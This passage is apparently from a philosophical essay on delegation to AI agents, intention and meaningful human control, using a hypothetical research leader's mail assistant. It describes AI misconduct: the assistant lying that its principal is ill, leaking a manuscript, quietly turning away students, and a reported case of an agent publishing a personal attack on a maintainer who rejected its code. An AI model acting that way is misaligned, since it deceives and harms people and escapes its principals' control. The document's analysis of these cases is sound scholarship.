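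Computer scientists took up Bratman's theory early. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, calls it the most commonly accepted theory of agency among researchers who build systems of many interacting programs. These researchers turned the theory into the belief-desire-intention model, in which a program holds beliefs about the world, picks a goal from among its desires and adopts partial plans for reaching it. But a program with this structure may still lack the person's own beliefs and plans, and it needs the relevant ones to fill in her policy as she would.

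Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, separates proximal intentions, which are intentions to do something now, from distal intentions, which concern the future. Suppose that on Monday you intend to phone your sister on Wednesday. That distal intention leads to a proximal intention on Wednesday to dial, which moves your hand. (Baum and colleagues use the same terms differently, for the reasons a system should answer to.) When the research leader delegates, her distal intention to turn down summer travel leads to a proximal intention on Monday to type a rule. On Wednesday she has no intention to send anything, and perhaps nobody does.

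If an intention has to be the immediate cause of an action, as Mele has proposed, then her action was the typing and the refusal was one of its effects. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt instead defines an action as behaviour that the person guides while it is going on. Delegation takes away that guidance. If she had been writing the refusal herself, she might have stopped at the organiser's name and remembered that they once shared an office.

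She can restore some proximal intentions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists points where a person can make a choice in an AI agent's run, from setting the goal and approving a plan to confirming a single transaction or inspecting the finished result. She sees something different at each point. If she approves the plan "decline the three summer invitations", she makes a real decision, but she won't notice that one of the three has the wrong date.

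### Do conscious intentions cause anything?

The discussion so far assumes that intentions cause actions when people act alone, which some scientists have doubted. In the early 1980s, the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and to note the position of a spot on a clock face when they first became aware of wanting to move. He also recorded electrical activity from their scalps. A slow build-up called the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, while the reported awareness came about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts the movement before the person consciously wants it, although he thought the person still had time to consciously veto it.

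The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002) that we infer we willed an action when we had a matching thought just before it and see no other cause. This inference can be wrong, so the feeling of having caused an action doesn't show that the conscious thought caused it.

Mele answers that Libet's early brain activity need not be a decision. It might be an urge, or a preparation that only sometimes leads to an intention. Libet averaged his recordings backwards from the moment the muscle moved, so he could not see how often the same activity occurred without a movement. An intention that arises 200 milliseconds before a movement is also early enough to help cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers now widely regard the radical conclusions from Libet's work as faulty in both their concepts and their evidence. The topic is still open,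 and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, examines what causal role conscious states may play in shaping what we do.

Libet's volunteers had also agreed beforehand to flex their wrists. That distal intention was conscious, and without it they would have made no movements to record. Since delegation works through distal intentions, studies of planning provide better evidence. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer uses the term "implementation intention" for a plan of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". His 2006 meta-analysis with Paschal Sheeran, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests of whether such plans help people reach their goals. The average effect was d = 0.65, so if results follow a bell curve, the average planner did better than roughly 74% of the people in the comparison groups. In a study Mele likes to cite, women who meant to examine their breasts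 for lumps within the next month wrote down when and where they would do it. All of them did, compared with 53% of women who had the same goal but no such plan.

This is good evidence that forming a plan makes a difference, and Mele takes it as evidence that conscious intentions do. Wegner could still say that the unconscious processes behind the plan produce the effect, because no experimenter has given people the plan while removing their awareness of it. Mele would be content if whatever in the brain underlies the conscious plan produced the effect, and that seems enough for control. The size of the effect is less certain, since meta-analyses tend to overstate effects when studies that found nothing stay unpublished.

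The research leader's rule has the form of an implementation intention: if an invitation falls outside term and involves travel, decline it. Gollwitzer argues that such plans work because they hand control to the situation, so a person responds to the cue almost automatically. In a way, she was already delegating before she had any software. But the volunteers in these studies carried out their plans themselves, so the effect of 0.65 doesn't measure how well a mail assistant would follow hers.

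### Pigs and neurophysiologists

A person's intention can cause the outcome she intended without her having brought it about intentionally. Philosophers call the route from intention to outcome in such cases a deviant causal chain. In Davidson's best-known example, which he took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. The man wanted this death and caused it, but he didn't kill his enemy intentionally. In another of Davidson's examples, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. Unlike the shooter, who fired on purpose, the climber did nothing on purpose.

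Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what the right sort of route is, and Keil defends this doubt in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* Keil objects to defining a deviant chain as one that departs from the person's plan, because the world is more detailed than any plan and so almost everything departs from our plans a little. He compares intentions to novels. Flaubert never tells us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about it, whereas every real person either has one or doesn't. Similarly, the shooter hadn't thought about pigs, so they contradicted nothing in his plan.

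Delegating a task largely means leaving such details open. The research leader deliberately left the wording and timing of the refusals to the assistant, so nothing has gone wrong when it chooses them. But suppose she tells it to get a colleague's visit moved until after a grant deadline, expecting it to propose some dates. Instead, it writes to the colleague that she is ill. He postpones, and she later finds out about the lie. The visit has moved, as she wanted, and the lie contradicts nothing in her instruction, but she would sincerely say that she didn't mean it to be done that way.

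One proposed solution to the problem of deviance is to count a result as intentional only if it comes about roughly as planned. This doesn't help much here, because the research leader's plan was for the assistant to find a way, and it did. Keil considers intentions that allow any route to the goal and concludes that nobody has them. If we could intend whatever happens to work, we could no longer tell what we do from what happens to us. He is probably right about the research leader, who left the method open assuming, without saying so, that it would be a normal one.

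The lie resembles the pigs in that she got what she wanted by a route she hadn't imagined. But the pigs trampled the victim by chance, whereas the assistant chose its message because it was likely to work. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a definition that makes this difference precise. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if she would have had no reason to act as she did had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

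By this definition, the research leader intended the postponement but not the lie, because she would still have wanted the visit moved if her colleague had already believed she was ill. In that case the assistant could have skipped that part of the message, so in this sense it did intend the lie. Ward and colleagues designed the definition to apply to a program's behaviour without taking a view on whether the program has a mind, though no version of it attributes any intention to the pigs.

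In a closer parallel from the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions from her brain and stimulates her nerves so that her body does exactly what she intends. Her movements would have been different had she intended something else, but Peacocke denies that they are her actions, because her intentions cause them only through another person's decision. The philosopher John Bishop adds that how her body moves is still up to the neurophysiologist, even if his policy is always to comply.

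A person can still control her own movement when someone else is part of the causal chain. Bishop imagines an assistant who merely holds together the wires that connect the patient's nerves, and nobody would deny that the patient then moves her own arm. He thinks this is because signals about the movement travel back to her brain, so she can correct it as she goes, whereas the neurophysiologist keeps those signals to himself. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that he could easily pass them on. She would then get the same information as she does with the assistant, but what her arm did would still be up to him. If that objection is right, sending the research leader a full log of every reply doesn't by itself make the replies her own.

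Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that a machine could take the neurophysiologist's place. He imagines an implanted device that carries out a person's intentions only when they agree with its designer's. The device needs no intentions of its own, because it puts the designer's into effect. A mail assistant is somewhat like this if its maker programmed it to follow only instructions that fit company policy. But Buckareff's argument doesn't cover the lie about the illness, because the lie came from training and no designer intended it.

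All these cases also concern a person's control over her own body, and the research leader controlled hers when she typed her instruction. *Agential Systems* says in a footnote that the situation is quite different when one person's complete action leads another person to act, as when you ask someone for a favour. Sending an instruction to an AI agent is more like that. The neurophysiologist's patient performs no action of her own, whereas the research leader intentionally asked for a postponement, and the assistant pursued it by lying, which she didn't intend. The lie is more like the work of an overzealous employee than like the cases of the pigs or the neurophysiologist, although the assistant, unlike an employee, may not be someone who can act.

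### Would changing the intention change the outcome?

The philosopher of science James Woodward proposed a test for causes that we can apply without settling any of this. One thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a change to the supposed cause that leaves alone everything else that might affect the outcome by a different route. Buckareff points out that Woodward means this as a method for reasoning about causes, not a theory of what causation is. Davidson and the philosophers who explain Mary's asparagus without causes could therefore both use it.

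To test the rule about invitations, we would keep the college's message, the calendar and the model version the same, and change only the rule, so that it welcomes summer travel. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so we would need many runs under each rule. If the assistant declined 97 times out of 100 under the old rule and 4 times under the new one, the rule would clearly make a difference. If it declined just as often under both, perhaps because its maker had set it to turn down all travel, then the research leader got the refusal they wanted but didn't cause it. Ward and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a spy who signals a submarine to sail into a minefield. If the signal never arrives and the submarine sails there anyway, the spy didn't intentionally cause it to do so.

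This tests her instruction, though, rather than her intention. The assistant has access only to what she writes and how she sets it up. By "keep unpublished work confidential" she might mean that it shouldn't reveal any figures, or that it shouldn't even hint that there is a result. If she would write the same four words in either case, changing her intention wouldn't change the replies, however faithfully the assistant follows the words. Someone who varied only the instructions would find that the system responds to her and would overlook that her intention can change without affecting the replies.

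The test is also easy to pass. If the man with the gun hadn't wanted his enemy dead, he wouldn't have fired and the pigs wouldn't have stampeded, so his intention was a cause of the death. But if he had meant only to wound his enemy, or to kill somebody standing nearby, the pigs would still have trampled the same man. Woodward calls the missing feature causal specificity, meaning how finely differences in a cause determine differences in its effect. He compares a radio's power switch, which determines only whether there is any sound, with its tuning dial, which determines which station you hear. Like the switch, the shooter's intention determined only whether the man was trampled.

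Keil thinks this sort of comparison can't rescue Davidson's theory, because it relies on facts about what would have happened that the person couldn't have known when she acted. That is a problem for defining intentional action, but not for finding out afterwards how much control a person had. Peacocke's patient is a harder problem, because her intentions determine her movements in fine detail, but someone else decides whether they do. So high specificity shows that the outcome follows the person's intention, but not that it would still follow it if the program or the company in between changed.

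### An illustration in bits

Specificity comes in degrees, which information theory can measure. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list one such measure, causal channel capacity, among several ways to express how much influence a system's choices have. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real assistant.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the research leader gives the assistant one of four equally likely instructions for each message: accept, decline, suggest another date or pass it to a colleague. Under each instruction, the assistant can word the reply in eight ways and either mention her group's newest result or leave it out, which makes sixteen equally likely courses of action. No course of action falls under more than one instruction.

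That makes 4 × 16 = 64 possible outcomes. Since 64 is 2 to the power of 6, identifying which one occurred takes six yes-or-no questions, or 6 bits. Once we know the instruction, 16 outcomes remain possible, which is 4 bits. The instruction therefore determines 6 − 4 = 2 bits and the software determines the other 4.

Now suppose she also chooses, with equal probability, whether the software must mention the new result or leave it out. Either way, the software has eight courses left to choose from, or 3 bits. There are still 64 possible outcomes, but she now fixes 3 bits and the software fixes 3, so her share has risen from a third to a half.

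| What the person chooses | Possible outcomes | Total | Person | Software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of four instructions | 64 | 6 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| An instruction and one of two constraints | 64 | 6 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| An instruction, under a constraint that never varies | 32 | 5 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| An instruction that the software ignores | 16 | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |

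In the last row, the research leader still chooses an instruction every time, but the choice makes no difference because all four instructions lead to the same sixteen courses.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses a very similar calculation for a person's share in the output of a partly automated system. The share is the uncertainty about the output that remains once we know everything the automation did, divided by the total uncertainty. If we treat the mail assistant's choice as a random draw that doesn't depend on her instruction, this gives 2/6 in the first row and 3/6 in the second. ResQu assumes that a system's statistical behaviour stays the same over time, so if a company replaces the language model overnight, the shares would have to be worked out again.

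The third row shows a stranger limitation, which is that the measure counts only choices that vary. Suppose the result is secret and she always tells the assistant to leave it out. She has ruled out half of the possible outcomes, including all the ones she feared, but the measure stays at 2 bits. Channel capacity handles this better because it measures how much her choices *could* convey if she varied them as informatively as possible. If the assistant would mention the result whenever she asked, her control over that detail counts as a full bit even if she never asks.

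Neither measure shows whether the assistant does what she wants. Suppose it always accepts when she says "decline" and declines when she says "accept". Her instruction still fixes 2 bits, because anyone who knew it could predict the outcome just as well. She could learn to ask for the opposite of what she wants, but by then the assistant would have accepted several conferences she meant to decline. Comparing amounts of agency across different kinds of work is also risky. Swarup wants theories of agency to use numbers but warns against such comparisons, since whether a doctor or a lawyer has more agency depends on whether the problem is medical or legal.

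Every bit also counts the same, whatever it is about. In the first row, the assistant fixes 4 bits and the research leader fixes 2. If the result is already public and she cares only whether the answer is yes or no, her 2 bits cover everything she wanted to decide, and the assistant's 4 affect only style. But if the result is secret and she has set no constraint, one of the assistant's 4 bits decides whether it gets out, and she would gladly give up both of hers to control that one.

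## When is a system under meaningful human control?

The theory of meaningful human control starts from what ought to affect the outcome. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. The second, tracing, is that at least one person understands the system and is in a position to answer for what it does.

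### From weapons to free will

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and by 2014 it was a central theme in United Nations talks. Many governments liked the principle, but nobody had a detailed account of what it meant. Still, having a human involved was clearly not enough. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the attack, but he has no information that would let him decide against it.

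To work out what such a soldier lacks, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to the philosophy of free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, provided that they have the right kind of control. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two American compatibilists, described this as guidance control in a 1998 book. A person has guidance control over an action if:

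- the process behind her decision is moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a good range of cases it would lead her to recognise strong reasons to act differently, and to do so;
- the process is her own, meaning that she sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for those effects.

Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person in the street who needs help, know she ought to go out, and still be unable to. Her decision process doesn't respond to the reason she recognises. A brainwashed person responds to someone else's reasons rather than her own. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because she knew the coin was random and chose to rely on it.

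The coin is a simple case of delegation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go further and treat machines and the people who work with them as parts of the process by which someone decides and acts. This lets them apply both of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions to a commander with a drone, or to a research leader with a mail assistant.

### Tracking

For tracking, they combine responsiveness to reasons with the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Nozick holds that to know something, you must believe it in a way that tracks the truth. Suppose you see Roger Federer win match point at Wimbledon and switch off the television. Rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final. Play later resumes and Federer wins again. Your belief that he is this year's champion is true, but you would have held it even if he had lost, so Nozick denies that you knew it.

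Applied to a system and a relevant human reason for it to behave in a certain way, this comes to roughly the following:

- if the reason didn't hold, the system wouldn't behave that way;
- if the reason held, the system would behave that way, even if other circumstances were somewhat different.

A system can give the right results and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to separate wolves from huskies without error but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A mail assistant that always did the opposite of what the research leader told it would also fail, even though its behaviour would vary with her instructions.

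A system has to track facts as well as people's reasons. A targeting system must detect whether children are present and hold fire if they are, because the commander regards their presence as a reason not to attack. The theory doesn't require perfect reliability, so someone has to decide how reliable a system must be for a given purpose.

It also leaves open which humans' reasons the system should track. They may be the designer's or the legislature's instead of the user's, and they may be bad reasons, so meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good conduct. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that this weapon can satisfy both conditions, because it does what she deliberately uses it to do.

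### Tracing

Tracing builds on the requirement that the decision process be the person's own. A driver who is too drunk to steer has little control at the moment of the crash, but he chose to drink knowing that he would drive, and moral philosophers trace his responsibility back to that choice. When machines are involved, responsibility can trace back to someone else. A pilot should check before take-off that the cockpit systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. But he also has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if they did their work badly, the responsibility may be theirs.

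The condition is that at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system both:

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

At least one person must meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that its use is the military's concern, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. Between them, the two groups have all the necessary knowledge, but the weapon is still outside meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent an accident, not only that someone can be blamed afterwards. Here the programmers aren't motivated,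 and the commanders don't know that there is anything to prevent.

Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the theory is deliberately vague about how much a person has to understand about the system. She might need to know only how it typically behaves, or she might need expert knowledge of its inner workings. Even developers can explain little of how a large language model arrives at a particular sentence, so on the stricter reading hardly any current AI agent would count as being under meaningful human control.

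### Control without steering

Neither condition specifies when the person has to act. In the weapons debate, Peter Asaro argued that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replied that commanders can keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda on the principle that a person can control an outcome without being near it in space or time and without being its immediate cause.

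This follows from how Fischer and Ravizza understand responsiveness, as a disposition of the process that actually operates. We imagine other situations only to find out what that disposition is, so nobody has to bring them about. Similarly, a tracker fund follows the stock market without its investors having to choose shares every morning.

But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether civilians might be in the area, whether the enemy could tamper with the software, and whether his staff could shut the weapon down immediately, and he may not be able to do so even if a rule requires it.

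Designers can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A driverless car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it has a lane to itself. Similarly, the research leader could keep unpublished manuscripts in a folder that the mail assistant can't open, so the assistant wouldn't need to judge who may see them.

### Getting home safely

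Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness*, try to make tracking specific enough for engineers to use. They start from a 1985 model in which the traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving into strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvres (such as overtaking) and operational control (steering and braking). They worry that by this standard a person might count as controlling a car merely because it follows her general plan, even if she has no idea how it does so.

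They instead order reasons by how closely each one influences what the system does. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now, are simple and close to the behaviour. Distal reasons, such as the plan to get home safely or the aims behind a traffic law, are more complex and more remote, and they usually take effect through proximal ones. A turn to the right may serve the driver's intention to leave the motorway, her plan to go home, and her wish to be rested for work the next day. Only the order matters, so if someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, her intention is still the most proximal reason for the turn, even though the signal takes about 14 minutes to arrive.

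In 2016 the driver of a Tesla Model S died when the car, in its Autopilot mode, hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The company argued that he hadn't been monitoring the car as he was supposed to. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio agree that the car responded to proximal reasons. If he had braked in time, it would have stopped, just as an old car would. But responding to his commands was not enough to carry out his plan to arrive safely, because the car was not designed to act on that plan when he stopped paying attention. It could have been designed to slow down and pull into the emergency lane after he had ignored several warnings.

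From this they conclude that more automation can mean more human control. They imagine a driver called Lucy who distrusts her car's autopilot and drives home through thick fog herself. The car lets her, but it swerves when she is about to hit a wreck she can't see. It acts on a proximal reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distal one. Lucy's wish to keep driving straight ahead conflicted with her more distal and stronger wish to get home.

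In a companion story, John comes to the same wreck and tries to drive past. His car pulls over, disables the controls and tells him to get out and help. The rule is the same, but here the distal reason is society's duty to rescue people, and it overrides John's plan to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they aren't campaigning for such cars, and that a different rule could give users more freedom. John's car may well be under meaningful human control, though not John's. So if a company claims its mail assistant is under human control, the research leader should ask whose reasons the assistant tracks.

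### The mail assistant's week

The assistant meets the tracking condition for her rule about summer travel. It would not have sent that refusal if the small college had proposed a day in November, or if she had dropped the rule.

Baum and colleagues describe a failure that is much harder to notice. Over a week, the assistant declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as that the slot is taken. But most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask for supervision at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the calendar. The research leader considers mentoring one of her main duties and would never have agreed to this, but she couldn't discover it by reading any single refusal. The assistant would have declined exactly the same meetings if she had cared nothing for mentoring, so it doesn't track that reason. As with the Tesla,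 each step is responsive but the larger purpose still fails.

Now suppose she spent two weeks testing the assistant on old correspondence before giving it access to her mail. She learned that it mistakes some journalists for colleagues, and she knows that people will hold her responsible if it reveals too much. She meets both parts of the tracing condition.

Suppose the company's engineers know that the assistant will sometimes attach a manuscript when a correspondent asks politely, but regard their customers' letters as their customers' business. The research leader accepts responsibility for her letters but believes that the assistant can't send attachments. Tracing fails in this case. If the company had explained this behavior clearly in the instructions and she hadn't read them, she would arguably have been "in a position to understand", and tracing might succeed. Tracing can also lapse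 if the company replaces the language model overnight, because much of what she learned in two weeks of testing may no longer apply.

### Whose reasons, and of what kind?

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that people who apply the theory haven't been clear about what a reason is. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as Alida's belief that it will rain and her wish to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If it isn't going to rain, Alida has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write about intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. This distinction is independent of their scale from proximal to distal reasons, because reasons at either end can be motivating or normative.

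Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza's account only makes sense in those terms. A drug addict acts on a motivating reason every time she takes the drug. She lacks control because she can't respond to her normative reasons, the facts that count against taking it. Similarly, suppose the research leader wrongly believes that her funder's contract forbids interviews, so she has the assistant refuse them all. An assistant that tracks only her beliefs will keep refusing.

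Kozlovski doubts that this is always what we want. A gambler tells his driverless car to take him to the casino, where he intends to lose his child's college fund. It is a terrible decision, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One remedy from the literature is to set limits in advance on which reasons a system may consider, so that the car does not evaluate a passenger's choice of destination. The mail assistant would probably only need to point out the mistake about the contract and leave the decision to the research leader.

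Veluwenkamp also sees a problem with his own proposal. Some reasons are agent-relative, meaning that they belong to a particular person, such as my reason to visit a woman because she is my mother. Others are agent-neutral. If the reason for the visit is that it would make her happy, anyone who could go has that reason. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, the operator of a driverless car and its designer have the same moral reasons, so finding that the car tracks those reasons can't show which of the two is in control and responsible.

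He considers three responses. Supporters of the theory could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would commit them to rejecting utilitarianism. They could go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but they would lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's account. The third option, which he prefers, is to use tracking only to judge how the system behaves and tracing to identify who is responsible.

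Baum and colleagues reply that reasons belong to a particular person because of the roles she holds. The research leader should protect unpublished work as a member of her university, and make time for students as their supervisor. Even if confidentiality ultimately rests on reasons that everyone shares, it becomes a reason for her assistant because of her roles. They accept that the theory therefore applies only when there is a principal with such roles.

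The reply explains why these reasons are hers, but it doesn't show that they are only hers. If a colleague supervises the same students, he has the same duty to see them, and an assistant that tracks the duty tracks his reason as much as hers. She differs from him because she set the assistant up and knows what it does, but both facts concern tracing rather than tracking. So Baum and colleagues may be right about where the reasons come from, but Veluwenkamp is still right that tracking alone can't identify the person responsible.

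### When the reasons don't settle it

The theory leaves open which reasons are relevant, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that reasonable people may disagree about this. Kozlovski's main objection is that even when people agree on the relevant reasons, those reasons together sometimes don't favour one option. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually doesn't.

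Suppose a student needs urgent help on the day the research leader's report to her funder is due. Both demands on her time are relevant distal reasons, so a rule that puts distal reasons first doesn't help her choose. Kozlovski reads Mecacci and Santoni de Sio as giving each reason a numerical score, and objects that no unit exists for measuring reasons. This is a little unfair, since they say that only the relative position of reasons matters. But being more remote doesn't make a reason more important, so the difficulty he raises remains.

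If the assistant puts off the student, it hasn't failed to track the research leader's reasons, because they supported either choice. Something else determined the choice, perhaps a habit from the assistant's training. This is also a problem for tracing, because when the student asks why, the research leader can mention the report but that doesn't explain why the report came first. Kozlovski's example is an imaginary meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy. It then says that the pear's sweetness was also a good reason to choose the pear, and that it doesn't rank creaminess above sweetness.

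The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that in such cases people can commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a new reason for it. If she is right, an assistant that picks an option without telling the research leader makes the kind of choice that the leader would most want to make herself. The assistant could refer these cases to her, but Kozlovski warns that if they are common, this would make a system much less useful. He leaves the solution to future research.

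### Unacceptable risk

Much of the interest in meaningful human control comes from the fear of responsibility gaps, in which a machine does harm and it seems that nobody can fairly be held responsible. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp have proposed that the real problem is a control gap. As Baum and colleagues put the idea, the task is to build systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable, and finding someone to blame is a different matter. (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use "control gap" in another sense, for cases like the Tesla, where the driver has stopped carrying out his plan and the car doesn't carry it out for him.)

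Suppose the research leader signs a statement accepting the blame for everything the assistant sends. There is now someone to blame, but the assistant leaks results as often as before. If it instead leaked one minor detail in twenty years, there might be nobody to blame, but few people would think she should have stopped using it.

This is a good reason not to treat a named culprit as a safety measure. But a system can pose an acceptable risk without being under human control. An assistant that answered every message with "Thank you, I will reply in person" would be very safe, but it would ignore nearly everything its principal wanted. Whether she controls her correspondence still depends on whether it tracks her reasons.

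### Could anyone measure it?

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure tracking or tracing in AI agents. One obstacle may be that, as Liu and Xu report, meaningful human control still has no generally accepted definition and there is no consensus on how to apply it.

Researchers could test tracking by extending Woodward's method of changing one thing and holding the rest constant. They could run the assistant twice on the same month of mail. In one run, the notes and old letters it can read would show that the research leader puts her students first, and in the other that she doesn't. If the assistant turned away the same share of students both times, it wouldn't be tracking that reason. The test should cover a month of mail because the failure that Baum and colleagues describe appears only across many replies.

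To assess tracing, researchers could ask her to predict what the assistant will do with fifty new messages, and compare her predictions with those of someone who has never used it. That would test whether she understands the assistant, though not whether she realises that others may hold her to account. Somebody would also have to decide how many correct predictions are enough, and the number should probably be higher for letters to journalists than for room bookings.

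## Does shared production of an action rule out human control?

Tracking and tracing both assume that a person has her own reasons and understanding, which we can compare with what the system does. The philosopher Sadjad Soltanzadeh thinks technology often helps form those reasons and that understanding. In a 2024 article in the journal *AI & Society*, he argues that when decisions result from interaction between people and machines, the people are not meaningfully in control. If he is right, clearer instructions won't give the research leader control of her correspondence, because she loses control by sharing the work at all.

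### The argument in four steps

Soltanzadeh also disputes the broader idea that inner capacities, such as reasoning and judging values, make someone an agent in the philosophical sense. Rules that require a "human in the loop" rely on this idea, since they are meant to improve results by placing a person with those capacities alongside a machine. But an operator brings those capacities along with the capacity to get tired, panic or lose concentration, so her presence doesn't guarantee better results.

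His case against control is more specific. He doesn't number the steps, but they are roughly these:

1. Deciding and intending can emerge from a person and a technology together, as when an officer identifies a missile with a radar set.
2. Nobody can trace the outcome of such a decision back to the person alone or to the device alone.
3. Control is a one-way relation, in which one party influences another and has decision-making power over it.
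4. So where technology shapes decisions in ways that neither its users nor its designers determined, people are not meaningfully in control.

### Deciding with a map

The first step is true if it means only that people often couldn't decide as they do without their tools. A hiker may need a map to find a lake, but she still decides to go there. The argument works only if the tool shapes the decision so deeply that no part of it is recognisably the person's. This does happen when a doctor sees a shadow on an ultrasound image, because she can't separate what she saw from what the machine's software drew.

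In the refusal to the small college, we can separate the research leader's contribution from the mail assistant's. She made the rule on Monday, the assistant judged on Wednesday that the invitation fell under it, and both steps are on record. Dividing the work would be much harder if the assistant had proposed ten rules on Monday and she had changed two and simply accepted the rest.

The second step assumes a stricter condition for tracing than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed. They require at least one person who understands the system and is in a position to answer for it, but they don't require an outcome to have a single author. An engineer can understand an engine that twelve people built. Mixed origins prevent tracing only if they make the result so hard to foresee that nobody understands the combination. This will be true of some systems and not others, depending on what people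 know. After a few months, the research leader may be able to predict quite well what she and the assistant will produce together, even if she couldn't say which of them contributed what.

### Must control run one way?

Control is one-way in the sense that if a rider controls where a horse goes, the horse doesn't control that too. But Soltanzadeh seems to infer that the controlled party can have no serious influence in return, and riding is a counterexample. The rider picks the path even though she can't ride without a horse, shifts her weight whenever it changes its stride, and would soon fall off if she stopped responding to it.

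In the 1940s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the general study of control and self-regulation. One of his examples was the thermostat. The room's temperature turns the heating on, and the heating changes the temperature, so each affects the other. Whoever sets the dial still controls how warm the room gets, because a different setting would have produced a different temperature.

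In *Can artificial agents act?*, Striano uses cybernetics to argue against treating agency only as a property of whole systems. An assembly line imposes its rhythm and even a posture on the worker, and Striano thinks we need to be able to say that one part of the system has this power over another. Otherwise we risk what he calls "techno-fatalism", in which outcomes just happen to us. His examples are of machines directing people, but if one part of a system full of feedback can direct another, there is no obvious reason why the directing part can't be a person.

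Many people who design shared control have abandoned the idea that control runs one way. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (2026), on systems that act through the user's body, reports that decades of work on automation show control to be "neither binary nor fixed but dynamically negotiated". *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026), a study of how online communities around AI agents talk about oversight, also favours treating control as something a team achieves, depending on its members' roles, information and rights to intervene.

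Changing the definition doesn't settle whether the person has control, though, because two parties can "negotiate" while one of them always gives way. We still have to ask which aspects of the outcome would have been different if the person had wanted them to be. That question makes sense whether influence runs one way or both.

Soltanzadeh's third step is most persuasive when the technology influences how a person chooses to control it. If the assistant's summaries make every summer invitation sound dull, the research leader may keep a rule that she would otherwise have dropped. The assistant will then faithfully follow a rule that it helped keep in place.

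### What nobody determined

Chai and Railton describe AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It made entirely novel moves, and its developers found that it improved as they removed human input. So the program shaped the outcome in ways nobody had determined. But its developers chose the game and the aim of winning, and few people mind which moves a chess program uses to win.

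Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a case from February 2026 in which a software maintainer reported that an AI agent wrote and published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The person who ran the agent had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the coding site and write a blog. He gave it few instructions and didn't read the post before it appeared. If the report is accurate, nobody controlled the attack, and Soltanzadeh's conclusion holds in this case.

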